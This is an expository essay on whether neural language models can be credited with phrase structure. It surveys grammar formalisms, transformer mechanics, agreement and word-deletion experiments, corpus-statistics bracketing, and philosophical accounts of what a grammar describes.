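# Can phrase structure be attributed to neural language models?

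## What phrase structure is, and what it would mean for a network to have it

Phrase structure is the way the words of a sentence group into phrases, and the phrases into larger phrases, until a single group covers the whole sentence. Linguists call each group a constituent and usually draw the nesting as a tree. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that computes how probable each word is, given the words around it. Researchers often write that a model represents phrase structure, or that it has learned syntax. But linguists devised the trees to describe languages or the people who speak them, and engineers did not build them into the networks. So the claim can mean several things, some of them much easier to establish than others.

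### Constituents and rewrite rules

Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Brackets mark its main constituents:

```
[S [NP The keys [PP to [NP the cabinet]]] [VP are [PP on [NP the table]]]]
```

S stands for the sentence, NP for a noun phrase (a group of words around a noun), VP for a verb phrase and PP for a prepositional phrase. A grammar is a finite set of rules that generates such sentences and gives each one its brackets. In the notation of Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, a textbook chapter, each rule rewrites one symbol as a sequence of others, and six rules are enough here:

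```
S → NP VP
NP → Det Nominal
Nominal → Noun
Nominal → Nominal PP
VP → Verb PP
PP → Preposition NP
```

Det is a determiner such as "the", and a Nominal is a noun with its modifiers but without its determiner. A word list completes the grammar, with entries such as Noun → keys, cabinet or table, and Verb → are. The first rule rewrites S as NP VP. The NP then becomes Det Nominal, the Nominal becomes Nominal PP to make room for "to the cabinet", and the rewriting continues until only words remain. The tree records these steps. The rules can also loop, because a Nominal can contain a PP, which contains an NP, which contains another Nominal ("the keys to the cabinet on the table..."). Six rules and seven words can therefore generate infinitely many sentences.

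The rules as they stand are too generous. Add "is" to the verbs and they also generate "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", which English speakers reject. The usual repair is to mark symbols for number:

```
S → NP[plural] VP[plural]
NP[plural] → Det Nominal[plural]
Nominal[plural] → Nominal[plural] PP
Nominal[plural] → Noun[plural]
VP[plural] → Verb[plural] PP
```

with a matching set for the singular. Now the plural marking starts at "keys", passes up through the Nominal to the whole subject, and there has to match the marking on the verb phrase. The singular marking of "cabinet" passes up to "the cabinet" and stops, because the PP above it carries no number. That is why the verb agrees with "keys" although "cabinet" stands right beside it. "Keys" is the head of the subject, the noun that fixes the number of the whole phrase. Psycholinguists call a noun like "cabinet", which comes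 between the head and the verb, an attractor.

Linguists infer constituents from how sentences behave, since the written text does not show them. One kind of evidence is substitution. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "they" can replace "the keys to the cabinet", but no single word can replace "cabinet are on", although those words are also adjacent. Jurafsky and Martin also observe that whole noun phrases can stand before a verb where most of their individual words cannot. Phrases can also move as units, as "the keys to the cabinet" and "on the table" do in "On the table are the keys to the cabinet".

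Ambiguity gives evidence of another kind. "She saw the man with the telescope" has two meanings, and two bracketings to go with them:

```
she [VP saw [NP the man [PP with the telescope]]]     (the man has the telescope)
she [VP saw [NP the man] [PP with the telescope]]     (she looks through it)
```

How the words are grouped explains the difference in meaning, since the words and their order are the same in both cases. In *Schrödinger's Tree*, a critical review of research on syntax in language models, Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) write that hardly anyone now disputes that some hierarchical structure exists, though theories differ over its form.

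A list of good and bad sentences gives much less evidence about the trees. Suppose we replace the three rules for NP and Nominal with two, NP → Det Noun and NP → NP PP. The new grammar generates exactly the same sentences as the six rules above, but it groups "the keys" together first and then adds "to the cabinet", while the old one groups "keys to the cabinet" and then adds "the". Linguists call two grammars weakly equivalent if they generate the same sentences but assign them different trees, and strongly equivalent if the trees are also the same, apart from the names of the symbols. This matters for networks because a model whose output perfectly fits one of these two grammars fits the other equally well.

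### The same sentence as a dependency tree

Much of the research on networks uses a different kind of diagram. A dependency tree has no phrase nodes. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Dependency Parsing*, explain, it consists only of labelled links from one word to another, and every word except the root depends on exactly one head. The most widely used standard is Universal Dependencies (UD), a community project with an inventory of 37 relations and almost 200 annotated collections in more than 100 languages. Under its guidelines the running example comes out like this:

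```
table                 root
├─ keys               nsubj (subject)
│  ├─ The             det   (determiner)
│  └─ cabinet         nmod  (modifier of a noun)
│     ├─ to           case  (preposition)
│     └─ the          det
├─ are                cop   (copula, the linking verb)
├─ on                 case
└─ the                det
```

Universal Dependencies' *Nonverbal Predication and Copulas in UD v2* makes "table" the root of "A book is on the table" and attaches both "book" and "is" to it. The words "keys" and "are" follow the same pattern, so the two words that agree have no direct link between them. Universal Dependencies explains that many languages, including Russian and Hebrew, often or always use no verb here, and the annotators want comparable trees across languages.

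Some phrases are easy to recover from this tree. For example, "keys" and everything below it form "the keys to the cabinet". Other phrases are lost. "Table" and everything below it form the entire sentence, so nothing in the tree corresponds to the verb phrase "are on the table". Kulmizev and Nivre describe conversion between the two formats as heuristic and lossy. So a researcher who finds a dependency tree in a network has not yet found phrase structure in the strict sense, even if the two descriptions overlap a good deal.

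### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain this design in *Transformers*, and the sentence about the keys is one of their examples. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We assume here that each word is one token. The network first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds information about the token's position. It then passes the vectors through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, each of which updates the vector at every position. The vector at a given position and layer is called an activation.

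Two operations do most of the work inside a layer. A feedforward step transforms each position's vector on its own. Attention moves information between positions, and it amounts to a weighted sum:

```
output at position i = sum over j ≤ i of  α(i,j) · v(j)
α(i,j) = softmax over j of  q(i) · k(j) / √d
```

Here v(j) is a transformed copy of the vector at position j, and the weight α(i,j) determines how much of it position i receives. The network computes this weight by comparing a "query" vector q(i) from position i with a "key" vector k(j) from position j (unrelated to the keys in the sentence), each with d entries. The softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. Each layer runs several such operations, called attention heads, in parallel and adds their results to the running vector at each position. The network converts the vector from the last layer into a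 probability for every token in its vocabulary.

When the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet", the network predicts the next word from the vector at the last position. That vector initially depends only on the word "cabinet" and its position. For the plural "keys" to make "are" more probable than "is", information about "keys" has to reach the last position, and only attention can move it there, either directly or through the words in between. The verb phrase has not appeared yet, so a left-to-right model could have at most part of the sentence's tree. Other models, such as BERT, use attention in both directions and are trained to predict hidden words from the words on either side.

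Training adjusts the network's weights to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in the text. The text has no brackets marking its phrases. None of the parts just described is labelled as a noun phrase, and Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, observe that the vectors have no transparent relation to the structures of linguistics. The structures may still be there. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a network that learned by predicting tokens can only predict tokens. The training task shapes the network but isn't a full description of what happens in it, so researchers have to examine the network to find out whether some pattern of activations plays the role of a phrase.

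### Structures and rules

Saying that a network has phrase structure can mean that, when it processes a particular sentence, it is in a state that carries that sentence's tree. It can also mean that the network contains something that corresponds to rules such as S → NP VP and applies it to many sentences. These claims are easy to confuse, and the ambiguity goes back to the notion of a grammar itself, which Jurafsky and Martin present both as a device for generating sentences and as a device for assigning structure to them.

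Rules and structures can occur without each other. A printed grammar contains rules but does not parse sentences, while a treebank, a collection of sentences that annotators have supplied with trees, contains structures but no separately stated rules. Reading rules off the trees in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection, yields about 4,500 different rules for expanding the verb phrase alone, because its flat trees need a new rule for nearly every arrangement of phrases after the verb. We cannot tell from the trees whether these rules are the grammar of English or an accident of how the annotators drew the trees. Similarly, finding a tree inside a model for each of a thousand sentences would not show which rules the model contains, or whether it contains any.

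### Four grades of attribution

The claim that a model has phrase structure has four versions of different strength. They roughly follow the order in which Millière and Buckner discuss the evidence, from behaviour to decoding to deliberate changes inside the network.

*Conformity* is the weakest. It holds if the model's outputs are as they would be if the model respected phrase structure, whatever goes on inside. The usual test uses minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one feature which makes one of them grammatical and the other not. Kulmizev and Nivre set out four versions of the running example (an asterisk marks the bad ones):

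```
 The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
*The keys to the cabinet is on the table.
*The key to the cabinets are on the table.
 The key to the cabinets is on the table.
```

The model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and the reverse after "The key to the cabinets", where the head is singular and the attractor plural. A model that always gives the plural verb a higher probability fails half of this test, and one that copies the number of the nearest noun fails all of it. The test needs attractors because in most English sentences the nearest noun is the head of the subject, so copying its number usually gives the right verb. Linzen and Baroni describe an early network, trained specifically to predict the number of the verb, that was right more than 99% of the time on new sentences but 82% of the time on those with four attractors. A model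 that copies the number of the *first* noun would still pass on all four sentences above, and Linzen and Baroni report evidence that some networks do rely on the first noun where they should not. A claim of conformity therefore covers a wide range of constructions, and a single set of four sentences can only be part of the evidence for it.

*Decodability* holds if someone can predict the structure from the network's activations. Researchers test this with a probe, a small model that they train on activations paired with treebank annotations and then test on new sentences. In the running example, a probe should return "prepositional phrase" when given the activations for "on", "the" and "table", and "noun phrase" when given those for "the keys to the cabinet". The correct answer depends on the annotation. Kulmizev and Nivre illustrate the idea with a probe that labels "keys" as the subject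 of "are", but a probe trained on UD trees should attach "keys" to "table". Decodability also doesn't guarantee conformity, since a network could encode the right tree but not use it, and still put "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

*Causal use* rules that case out. It requires that the model's outputs depend on the activations that carry the structure, and depend on them because they carry it. To test this, researchers intervene on the model, changing its activations and recording what happens downstream. Suppose an experimenter could edit the activations after "The keys to the cabinet" so that they encode "cabinet" as the head of the subject, without changing either noun's number. If the model uses the tree, probability should shift from "are" to "is". The same edit after "The keys to the cabinets" should cause no shift, because both nouns are plural, and a shift there would suggest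 that the edit had merely damaged the network. This test is much more specific than showing that a model uses some grammatical information. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues in which erasing number information from a model's activations impaired its agreement. The result is good evidence that the model uses number, but number is a property of a word or phrase, and a model could use it without any tree.

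The strongest claim is *algorithmic correspondence*, which means that the steps of the network's computation match the steps of building a parse. A parser that applies the six rules above from the words upwards would combine "the" and "cabinet" into an NP, add "to" to make a PP, join that to "keys" to make a Nominal, and add the first "the" to complete the subject. A network that corresponds to this parser has a state for each of these phrases and computes it from the states for the phrase's parts. If an experimenter changed the state for "to the cabinet", the states for the larger phrases should change to match, and the state for "the cabinet" should stay the same. Causal use does not require this correspondence, because a network might find the head of the subject in a different way, store the result, and use it to predict the verb.

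Anyone who claims that a network implements a parser also has to specify which one. The CKY algorithm fills in a table of the constituents that each stretch of words could form. A shift-reduce parser moves words one at a time onto a stack and combines the items at the top. The two can produce the same tree through different steps, so a network that matched one parser's steps would not match the other's.

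We can clearly speak of rules only at this grade, because every combining step applies one. But the steps must also have something in common across phrases. If the network built "the cabinet" and "the table" by unrelated means, it would have two noun phrases but nothing that corresponds to the single rule NP → Det Nominal.

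## The view that language models do have phrase structure

Linguists infer a speaker's grammar from judgments about which sentences sound right, since no linguist has observed a noun phrase inside a speaker's head and speakers usually cannot state the grammar they know. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) argues that the same inference works for models. It draws on a principle from the cognitive scientists Piantadosi and Gallistel that, given enough data on what a system does, a researcher may infer an underlying formal structure, whether the system is a brain or a neural network. So if a model's responses follow the phrases as closely as a speaker's do, we would need some further reason to credit only the speaker with phrase structure. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that models have learned a good deal of real linguistic structure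 and do not rely purely on memorised text and superficial tricks.

People who accept this argument can still disagree about phrase structure. Futrell and Mahowald want to keep what linguists have discovered about the structure of language. They contrast their position with the view, which they attribute to Piantadosi (2023), that traditional theories proved useless for building the only machines that use language as people do, and that the theory of language should start again from neural networks. Someone who holds the latter view can say that a model has learned English grammar while denying that English grammar consists of rules such as S → NP VP. The claim that a model has learned syntax is therefore weaker than the claim that it has phrase structure.

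The parity argument is also only as good as the inference about people, and linguists do not base that inference on judgments alone. *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* (Liu, Xiang and Ding, 2024) cites several studies in which brain responses to sentences fit a hierarchy of phrases better than a sequence of words. A sceptic could even accept the parity and be cautious about speakers as well as models, because judgments about whole sentences cannot separate two weakly equivalent grammars, such as the two that group "the keys to the cabinet" differently.

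### Hard problems and shared solutions

The parity argument gives no reason to expect a network to arrive at the same structure as a person, and many critics expect that it won't. Futrell and Mahowald report these critics' objection that a neural network can approximate almost any pattern, so its success with language is no more informative than Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers could use to fit any planetary orbit around the Earth.

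The reply is the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins proposed in 2021. Easy problems have many solutions. Programmers have invented scores of algorithms for sorting a list of numbers, for example. Cao and Yamins call a problem hard if its solution has to satisfy many competing constraints at once. Few solutions can, so different systems that solve the problem probably resemble each other. Futrell and Mahowald think language is hard in this way, because a learner has to store a large vocabulary, extend it to new contexts, and still process sentences quickly.

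Proponents of this view cite vision as a precedent. Neuroscientists discovered in 1959 that neurons early in the visual system respond selectively to edges. Decades later, engineers who were not trying to imitate the brain trained networks to recognise objects. Yamins and colleagues showed in 2014 that such a network develops edge filters in its early layers and, in higher layers, units that correspond to later stages of visual processing in primates.

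For language the evidence is thinner, as Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge. They point to studies in which a model's activations predict activity in the language areas of the brain. They also see a parallel between how transformers handle agreement and cue-based retrieval, a theory on which a reader who reaches the verb searches memory for a noun with the right features. This parallel concerns how a verb is matched with its noun, and we would need more evidence to conclude that the reader and the network also share a tree.

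Models and people also face different constraints. A transformer has direct access to every earlier word in its context, while a listener hears the words once and soon forgets their exact form. If phrases are partly a way of coping with limited memory, they are less useful to a network. And even if models converged fully with the brain, they would have phrase structure only if the brain does. The principle makes some overlap between people and models likely, which is all that Futrell and Mahowald claim for it, but it doesn't establish what the overlap consists of.

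### Minimal pairs, from GPT-2 to a review of 337 studies

A model's grammar can't be tested just by checking whether it gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, because probability also depends on how common the words are. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common. Minimal pairs, in which a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence share nearly all their words, avoid this problem.

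Futrell and Mahowald give the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." A model that predicts each word from the previous three cannot choose correctly between "are" and "is" here, because "keys" is four words back. But in a test of this kind, GPT-2 always gave the correct verb the higher probability when the subject was plural, and did so 79% of the time when it was singular. Human accuracy on the same task is 85%.

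Another way to analyze the same data is to hold the verb constant and vary the subject. "Is" was more probable after the singular subject than after the matching plural one in every case, and "are" was more probable after the plural in 95% of cases. So even where GPT-2 preferred "are" after a singular subject, the subject's number still had an effect, making "is" more probable than it was after the plural.

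These results are old, and much more evidence now exists. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) systematically reviews 337 studies of syntax in transformers that had appeared by the end of July 2025. The most comparable figures come from BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". Of 368 results, broken down by type of construction, all but eight are above the baseline. The best model equals or beats people in seven of the eleven categories.

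Accuracy varies a lot with the construction, where guessing would give 50%. The median is above 85% in every agreement category. It is below 75% for island effects, the restrictions on which parts of a sentence a question word can stand for, and for several phenomena that also involve meaning, including binding (which noun a word like "herself" can refer to), quantifiers, and words like "ever" that need a negative or similar context.

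Outside the benchmarks, Graichen and colleagues collected 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies covering 113 languages. Accuracy rises by about seven percentage points with each step up a scale of how many digital resources a language has. Models again score above average on agreement. But they score below average on "hierarchical structure", the category closest to the subject here, perhaps because it combines very different tests. BERT and its variants, a family that dates back to 2018, supply 58% of the data points in the whole review, so these numbers are a poor guide to what current models can do.

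High scores can also come from shallow cues. Futrell and Mahowald cite Vázquez Martínez and colleagues (2023), who found that an n-gram model, which uses only counts of short word sequences, does fairly well on some parts of BLiMP, though not as well as a neural model. BLiMP does not control for how frequent such sequences are, so a good score on those parts is weak evidence of sensitivity to phrases.

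Training a model on restricted text gives better control. Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues (2025), who trained networks on English-like text in which the subject always stands directly next to its verb. The text included sentences like "I saw the key to the cabinets" but none like "The key to the cabinets is on the table". Two rules fit such text equally well: the verb agrees with the head of its subject, or it agrees with the noun just before it. When "the key to the cabinets" is the subject, the first rule predicts "is" and the second predicts "are". Tested on such sentences, the networks generalised as people do, giving "is" the higher probability.

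This is the strongest of the agreement results, because the networks had no examples of long-distance agreement to memorise. But it does not rule out the first-noun rule if the subject is the first noun in every training sentence. Ruling that out would require test sentences in which another noun comes before the subject, such as "Near the cabinets the key is...".

Linguists have often argued that a learner needs built-in restrictions on the grammars it can consider, since any finite set of sentences fits countless grammars. Futrell and Mahowald answer that large networks, which are flexible enough to memorise their training data, often generalise better than restricted ones. They explain this by a soft preference for simple hypotheses, meaning that training tends to lead a network to a simple rule even though it could represent almost any rule. This preference could explain why a network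 learns the rule that follows the phrases. It also weakens the comparison with epicycles, because we can learn something about the hierarchical rule from the fact that a system regularly learns it when it could have learned almost any other. However, what is simple for a network need not look simple in a linguist's notation.

### The word-deletion experiment

Liu and colleagues wanted evidence about all the phrases in a sentence, whereas agreement tests depend on one relation. The final version of their study is *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025), 372 people took part: native speakers of Chinese or English, and Chinese speakers with English as a second language.

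The experimenters told people and models that a man called John has a special way of speaking, and that for "She had an idea" he says "she had". They then asked what he would say for "We put some orders together". The instructions never mentioned phrases or deletion. The answer "We put together" removes "some orders", which is a constituent, while "We put some" removes "orders together", which isn't. The demonstration always removed a constituent, but one example fits many rules, such as "drop the last two words". The experimenters recorded how often people and models removed a constituent from the new sentence.

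Liu and colleagues mainly tested the March 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT, with 7,200 puzzles per language in each of the main experiments. They cleared its history after every puzzle. On simple sentences written for the study, people removed a constituent 93% of the time in English (these were Chinese speakers working in their second language) and 97% in Chinese. Sentences from newspapers and magazines were harder, and human rates there were often below 75%. ChatGPT's rates were as follows:

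| Sentences | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, written for the study | 87% | 43% |
| From the press; demonstration removes a noun phrase | 62% | 47% |
| From the press; demonstration removes any constituent | 55% | 48% |

All of these rates are above the rate for randomly chosen strings of adjacent words. In many of the remaining answers, people and models added words, reordered them or left the sentence unchanged, rather than deleting the wrong string. In one of the experiments with press sentences, people removed a non-constituent of two or more words in only 7.3% of trials. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 gave broadly similar results to ChatGPT on the press sentences, though all these models are now several generations old.

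ChatGPT also resembled people in which constituent it removed. If the demonstration deletes a noun phrase directly under a verb phrase, and the new sentence is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", one could delete either another noun phrase, "the table", or the phrase directly under the verb phrase, "on the table". Both people and ChatGPT tended to match the phrase's position in English and its category in Chinese. This difference between the languages persisted when the experimenters used sentences with the same structure and word order in both. It is harder to explain by a general habit of removing whatever looks like a unit, since "the table" and "on the table" are both units.

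The experimenters then rebuilt whole trees from the deletions. They paired one sentence with hundreds of different demonstrations and counted which strings disappeared. In their worked example, 1,000 puzzles about "John found the cat" give these counts:

```
the cat          530
found the cat    440
John found        30

[John [found [the cat]]]     covers 530 + 440 = 970 deletions   (97%)
[[John found] [the cat]]     covers 530 +  30 = 560 deletions   (56%)
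```

The CKY algorithm here searches all possible binary trees and picks the one that covers the most deleted strings. For both people and ChatGPT, the best trees covered about 80% of the deleted strings and overlapped with the treebank's trees more than expected by chance.

CKY returns a tree for any set of strings, even random ones, so it matters that the experimenters put random deletions through the same procedure and got a worse fit. But each tree summarises hundreds of separate answers. In each answer ChatGPT removed only one string, which it could do without representing the rest of the tree. A Language Log reader similarly argued that recognising one constituent is different from representing the entire sentence as nested phrases, and that the task might be solvable by finding the most cohesive chunk of words.

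### What the referees questioned

The journal's *Peer Review File* (2025) shows how the claim changed under criticism. The submitted paper was about constituency. One referee objected that the experimenters had only compared constituents with everything else and had ignored other descriptions of sentence structure. In response, they compared how well several measures distinguished real deletions from random ones. The best measure in general was whether the deleted string was a constituent, but for ChatGPT in Chinese two measures based on dependency trees did about as well. The experimenters replaced "constituency" in the title with "tree-structured" and explained that they meant to contrast trees of either kind with a plain sequence of words. The revised claim is weaker but easier to defend. Since dependency trees leave out some phrases, evidence for a tree of either kind is not yet evidence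 for phrase structure.

Two referees worried that ChatGPT might have learned the answers from annotations, since treebank sentences circulate widely and linguistics articles contain labelled phrases. The experimenters therefore made up grammatical nonsense such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval". In the first version of this test, ChatGPT often declined to answer. After the experimenters chose demonstrations closer in structure to the test sentences, ChatGPT removed a constituent more than 70% of the time. Memory of the particular sentences can't explain this result, but ChatGPT may still have learned about noun phrases from texts that discuss them.

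To test whether simpler strategies could explain the result, the experimenters also trained a small network on the puzzle itself, giving it each word's position and a ready-made vector for its meaning and use. In the published version, this network had GPT-2's architecture without the usual training on text. It needed about 100 solved examples to match ChatGPT's rate on the press sentences and between 500 and 3,000 to match people's. So word positions and the properties of single words do not explain the original result. But this network had never processed running text, so it had no record of which words tend to follow which, and that is what makes a chunk cohesive.

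The experiment itself contains evidence that cohesion between words matters. Some verbs form a set phrase with their preposition, as "look" does with "at". The stronger this bond, the more often people and ChatGPT kept the pair and deleted only the noun phrase after it (the correlation was 0.44 for people and 0.56 for ChatGPT). The experimenters used this to show that ChatGPT was not just applying rules from a treebank, which would treat all these verbs alike. The result supports that conclusion quite well, but it also means that word statistics influence what ChatGPT treats as a unit.

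The results on ambiguous sentences fit poorly with the idea that the deletions reveal the tree of the sentence as understood. In "The guy caught the rat with a scar", the words "the rat with a scar" form a phrase on the sensible reading. In "The guy caught the rat with a trap", "with a trap" is sensibly read as modifying "caught", so "the rat with a trap" is not a phrase. A reader or model that deletes constituents of the tree it has built should therefore delete "the rat with a scar" more often than "the rat with a trap". Native speakers showed no significant difference, and ChatGPT showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. Only people with English as a second language behaved as predicted. The experimenters suggest that the task can be done without working out what the sentence means. If so, the deletions reflect which strings *can* be phrases, and tell us less about which tree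 a reader or a model assigns on a given occasion.

### Bracketing from word counts

In Language Log's *Latent trees* (2025), the linguist Mark Liberman responded to the study with a much simpler way to find constituents. Take a three-word expression, count how often each adjacent pair occurs in a large collection of text, and bracket the more frequent pair together. He had published the demonstration in 2003, using about a billion words of medical text:

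| Expression | First pair | Second pair | Bracketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| sickle cell anemia | 10,561 | 2,422 | [sickle cell] anemia |
| rat bile duct | 203 | 22,366 | rat [bile duct] |
| information theoretic criterion | 112 | 5 | [information theoretic] criterion |
| monkey temporal lobe | 16 | 10,154 | monkey [temporal lobe] |
| giant cell tumour | 7,272 | 1,345 | [giant cell] tumour |
| cellular drug transport | 262 | 746 | cellular [drug transport] |
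| small intestinal activity | 8,723 | 120 | [small intestinal] activity |
| inadequate topical cooling | 4 | 195 | inadequate [topical cooling] |

"Sickle cell" occurs more than four times as often as "cell anemia", which suggests grouping "sickle" with "cell", and sickle cell anemia is an anemia involving sickle cells. The counts give the right bracketing in all eight cases without any grammar or parser. These cases are illustrations rather than a test set, so they do not give an accuracy rate. Liberman attributes the result to the process that produced the text, which is sensitive to constituents and therefore affects which words occur together. Linguists have used this kind of evidence since the 1950s, when Zellig Harris used similar statistics to find the boundaries of words and their parts.

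Pair counts cannot handle "The keys to the cabinet are", because "cabinet is" is presumably more common than "cabinet are", and the verb agrees with "keys", which is further back. They would also be little use for "the obvious summer", which hardly anyone has ever written. A somewhat richer method, which counted kinds of words as well as individual words, could still handle the nonsense sentences, because articles, adjectives and nouns regularly occur in that order and "on" usually comes before such a group. A reader of Language Log objected that counting falls short for agreement and for linking pronouns to nouns, and Liberman replied that statistical approaches to those problems exist as well.

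A language model has learned far more from its text than a table of pairs contains, and Liberman does not deny that constituents are implicit in the model. But his counts limit what the deletion result can show. If the bracketing is already present in the statistics of the text, any good enough predictor of that text will tend to treat phrases as units, whatever its internal workings. Someone who saw only the eight answers from the table of counts might well think it contained a parser, but we would hardly say that it has phrase structure.

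### Drawing a tree on request

Current models can also write out a labelled tree when a user asks for one, which seems more direct. A referee pointed out that ChatGPT can produce brackets in the style of the Penn Treebank without an example, and asked how this related to the puzzle. The experimenters had ChatGPT parse the same sentences explicitly. Its trees matched the treebank about as well as the trees they had rebuilt from its deletions did. But the two sets of trees were different, and a good match on a sentence in one set did not reliably predict a good match in the other (the correlation stayed below 0.422 in every condition).

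The trees ChatGPT drew were also worse at explaining which strings it deleted than the trees reconstructed from its deletions. That comparison alone is not quite fair, since the experimenters had built the reconstructed trees to fit those deletions. But the reconstructed trees also explained the human deletions better than the trees ChatGPT drew.

Drawing a tree and treating phrases as units are at least partly separate abilities. Most speakers of English cannot draw a constituency tree, and nobody takes this as evidence that their sentences lack phrases. A student with a word list and a set of rules could also learn to draw correct trees for a language she does not speak, and a model whose training text includes linguistics textbooks may have acquired the skill in a similar way. The trees a model draws show how reliably it can apply a notation to sentences. We need other evidence to find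 out whether it relies on phrase structure when it predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

### From outputs to structure

Liu and colleagues believe their puzzle provides such evidence. In their reply to the referees, they define an "actively used" representation as one that directly influences behaviour and that researchers can infer from behaviour, as opposed to one that can merely be decoded. The tree is one explanation of the deletions, and a better one than word position. But they inferred its influence from the same deletions it is supposed to explain, and did not check it by intervening on the model. They could not have done so with ChatGPT, because outsiders have no access to its activations.

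More behavioural data of the same kind would not show that a model uses phrase structure. Even if a model chose the right verb in every agreement test, in every language, and always deleted a constituent, its outputs could come from a parser or from a learned combination of cues that never forms a phrase. Quine distinguished behaviour that merely fits a rule from behaviour that the rule guides, and the evidence described so far shows only fit.

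Conformity is still a substantial finding, because many linguists doubted that a system trained only on word sequences could achieve it. The evidence for it is good for agreement in English but patchier for other constructions and for languages with less text, so claims about language models need to specify the model, the language and the construction. In addition to evidence from outputs, Futrell and Mahowald cite studies that decode grammatical features from a model's activations, and they consider experiments that alter the activations especially promising.

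## The view that the attribution is a mistake

Some critics think the claim "this model has phrase structure" is incoherent, and others think it is false. For example, saying that a pocket calculator "contains number theory" is confused, because number theory is about numbers and a calculator is a machine for working with them. Saying that it "multiplies by repeated addition" is clear, but an engineer could open the machine and find that it works differently. Whether the claim about phrase structure is false depends on facts about particular models, but no experiment on a model could answer the objection that the claim is incoherent. Several well-known arguments support neither objection and show only that nobody has established the claim yet.

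### Four accounts of what a grammar describes

Zellig Harris and other American structuralists of the 1940s and 1950s took a grammar to describe regularities in a corpus, a collection of recorded utterances. Harris looked for discovery procedures, which Futrell and Mahowald explain as formal methods for finding, and even defining, the structures in a body of text. On this account, "the keys to the cabinet" is a noun phrase because it occurs in the same environments as other noun phrases. In a 1952 review of Harris's main book, Fred Householder contrasted linguists who think a language has a structure for them to discover ("God's truth") with those who think they impose one on a mass of data ("hocus-pocus"). If a tree is just a convenient summary of a corpus, attributing it to a network can only mean that the network's text conforms to the same summary.

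Noam Chomsky took a grammar to describe competence, the knowledge of a language that a speaker has but usually cannot state. Performance is what the speaker does on a given occasion, and it also depends on factors such as memory and attention. Someone who carelessly says "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" has made an error of performance but still has the competence to notice it. On this view, attributing a grammar to a network means claiming that it has an internal state that plays the role competence plays in a speaker, which is a coherent claim but could easily be false.

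Jerrold Katz argued in the early 1980s that a language is an abstract object, like a number or a set. English has sentences too long for anyone to utter, and on his view they have their structure whether or not any speaker exists. A grammar is true of English as arithmetic is true of numbers, and how people know English is a separate question for psychologists. The charge of incoherence is strongest here, because a noun phrase is no more inside a network than the number seven is inside a calculator. But the charge applies equally to brains, and a network could still compute a sentence's structure, just as a calculator computes sums without containing numbers. So Katz's account rules out saying loosely that a network contains phrase structure, and we can restate the claim as one about what the network computes.

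Scott Soames and Michael Devitt also separate linguistics from psychology, but they take its subject to be the public language that people use. Soames argued in 1984 that theories of a language and theories of its speakers address different questions and are judged by different evidence. In a 2006 book, Devitt compared linguistics to the study of the honeybee's dance. Karl von Frisch worked out how the dance indicates the direction and distance of food without knowing how the bee's brain controls it. The bee only has to produce dances that respect the rules. If grammars are like this, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" has phrase structure no matter who or what produced it. The model that produced it again only has to conform to the rules.

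Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, proposes that a language model could serve as a scientific model of a public language. It would stand in for the language, while linguists would still have to supply the theory. Structure found inside the network would then be evidence about English rather than about a mind. Grindrod also thinks that mental, social and abstract languages all deserve study. If he is right, "the model has learned English grammar" is ambiguous until we specify which kind of language we mean.

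### Whether a network can have competence

Danny Fox and Roni Katzir object that people who make agreement errors still have an error-free competence, whereas a network has only its error-prone performance. Futrell and Mahowald reply that researchers can distinguish competence from performance in networks too, for example by separating the information in a model's vectors from how well a simple decoder extracts it. They also appeal to the parity argument, since linguists can only infer people's competence from their performance too.

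The reply shows that the notion of competence can apply to a network, but the suggested distinction is a weak version of it, because a network may not use the information that a decoder can extract. We credit speakers with competence partly because they correct their slips when they hear them again. If a model's errors similarly disappeared when it had more chance to check, that would be better evidence of competence than decoding alone.

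Grindrod reports a more specific argument from Gabe Dupre, that a network which predicts text well has captured performance, while linguists want a theory of competence. People regularly say things like "You're going where?" and "Had lunch at Franky's earlier". Linguists have good reason to treat these as learned exceptions, because accommodating them would make the grammar of English much more complex. Training a network to predict text doesn't set them apart, since they are part of the text to be predicted. Linguists also draw on evidence from other languages, the brain and evolution, none of which plays any role in training a network.

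Grindrod accepts much of this but answers that competence is not the only thing linguists study. Also, no conclusion about phrase structure follows from Dupre's premises alone. A network that treats "You're going where?" as ordinary would have a different grammar from the one linguists attribute to speakers, but it might still group the words into phrases.

### Descriptions made for another purpose

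In a commentary printed with Futrell and Mahowald's article, Luca Capone and Alessandro Lenci argue that the origin of a concept matters more in linguistics than in physics or biology, because linguistics creates its own objects through concepts such as sign and structure. Researchers need a definition of a noun phrase before they can look for its neural correlate in the brain or for a noun phrase in a network. Whatever they find is therefore a noun phrase only by the linguist's definition.

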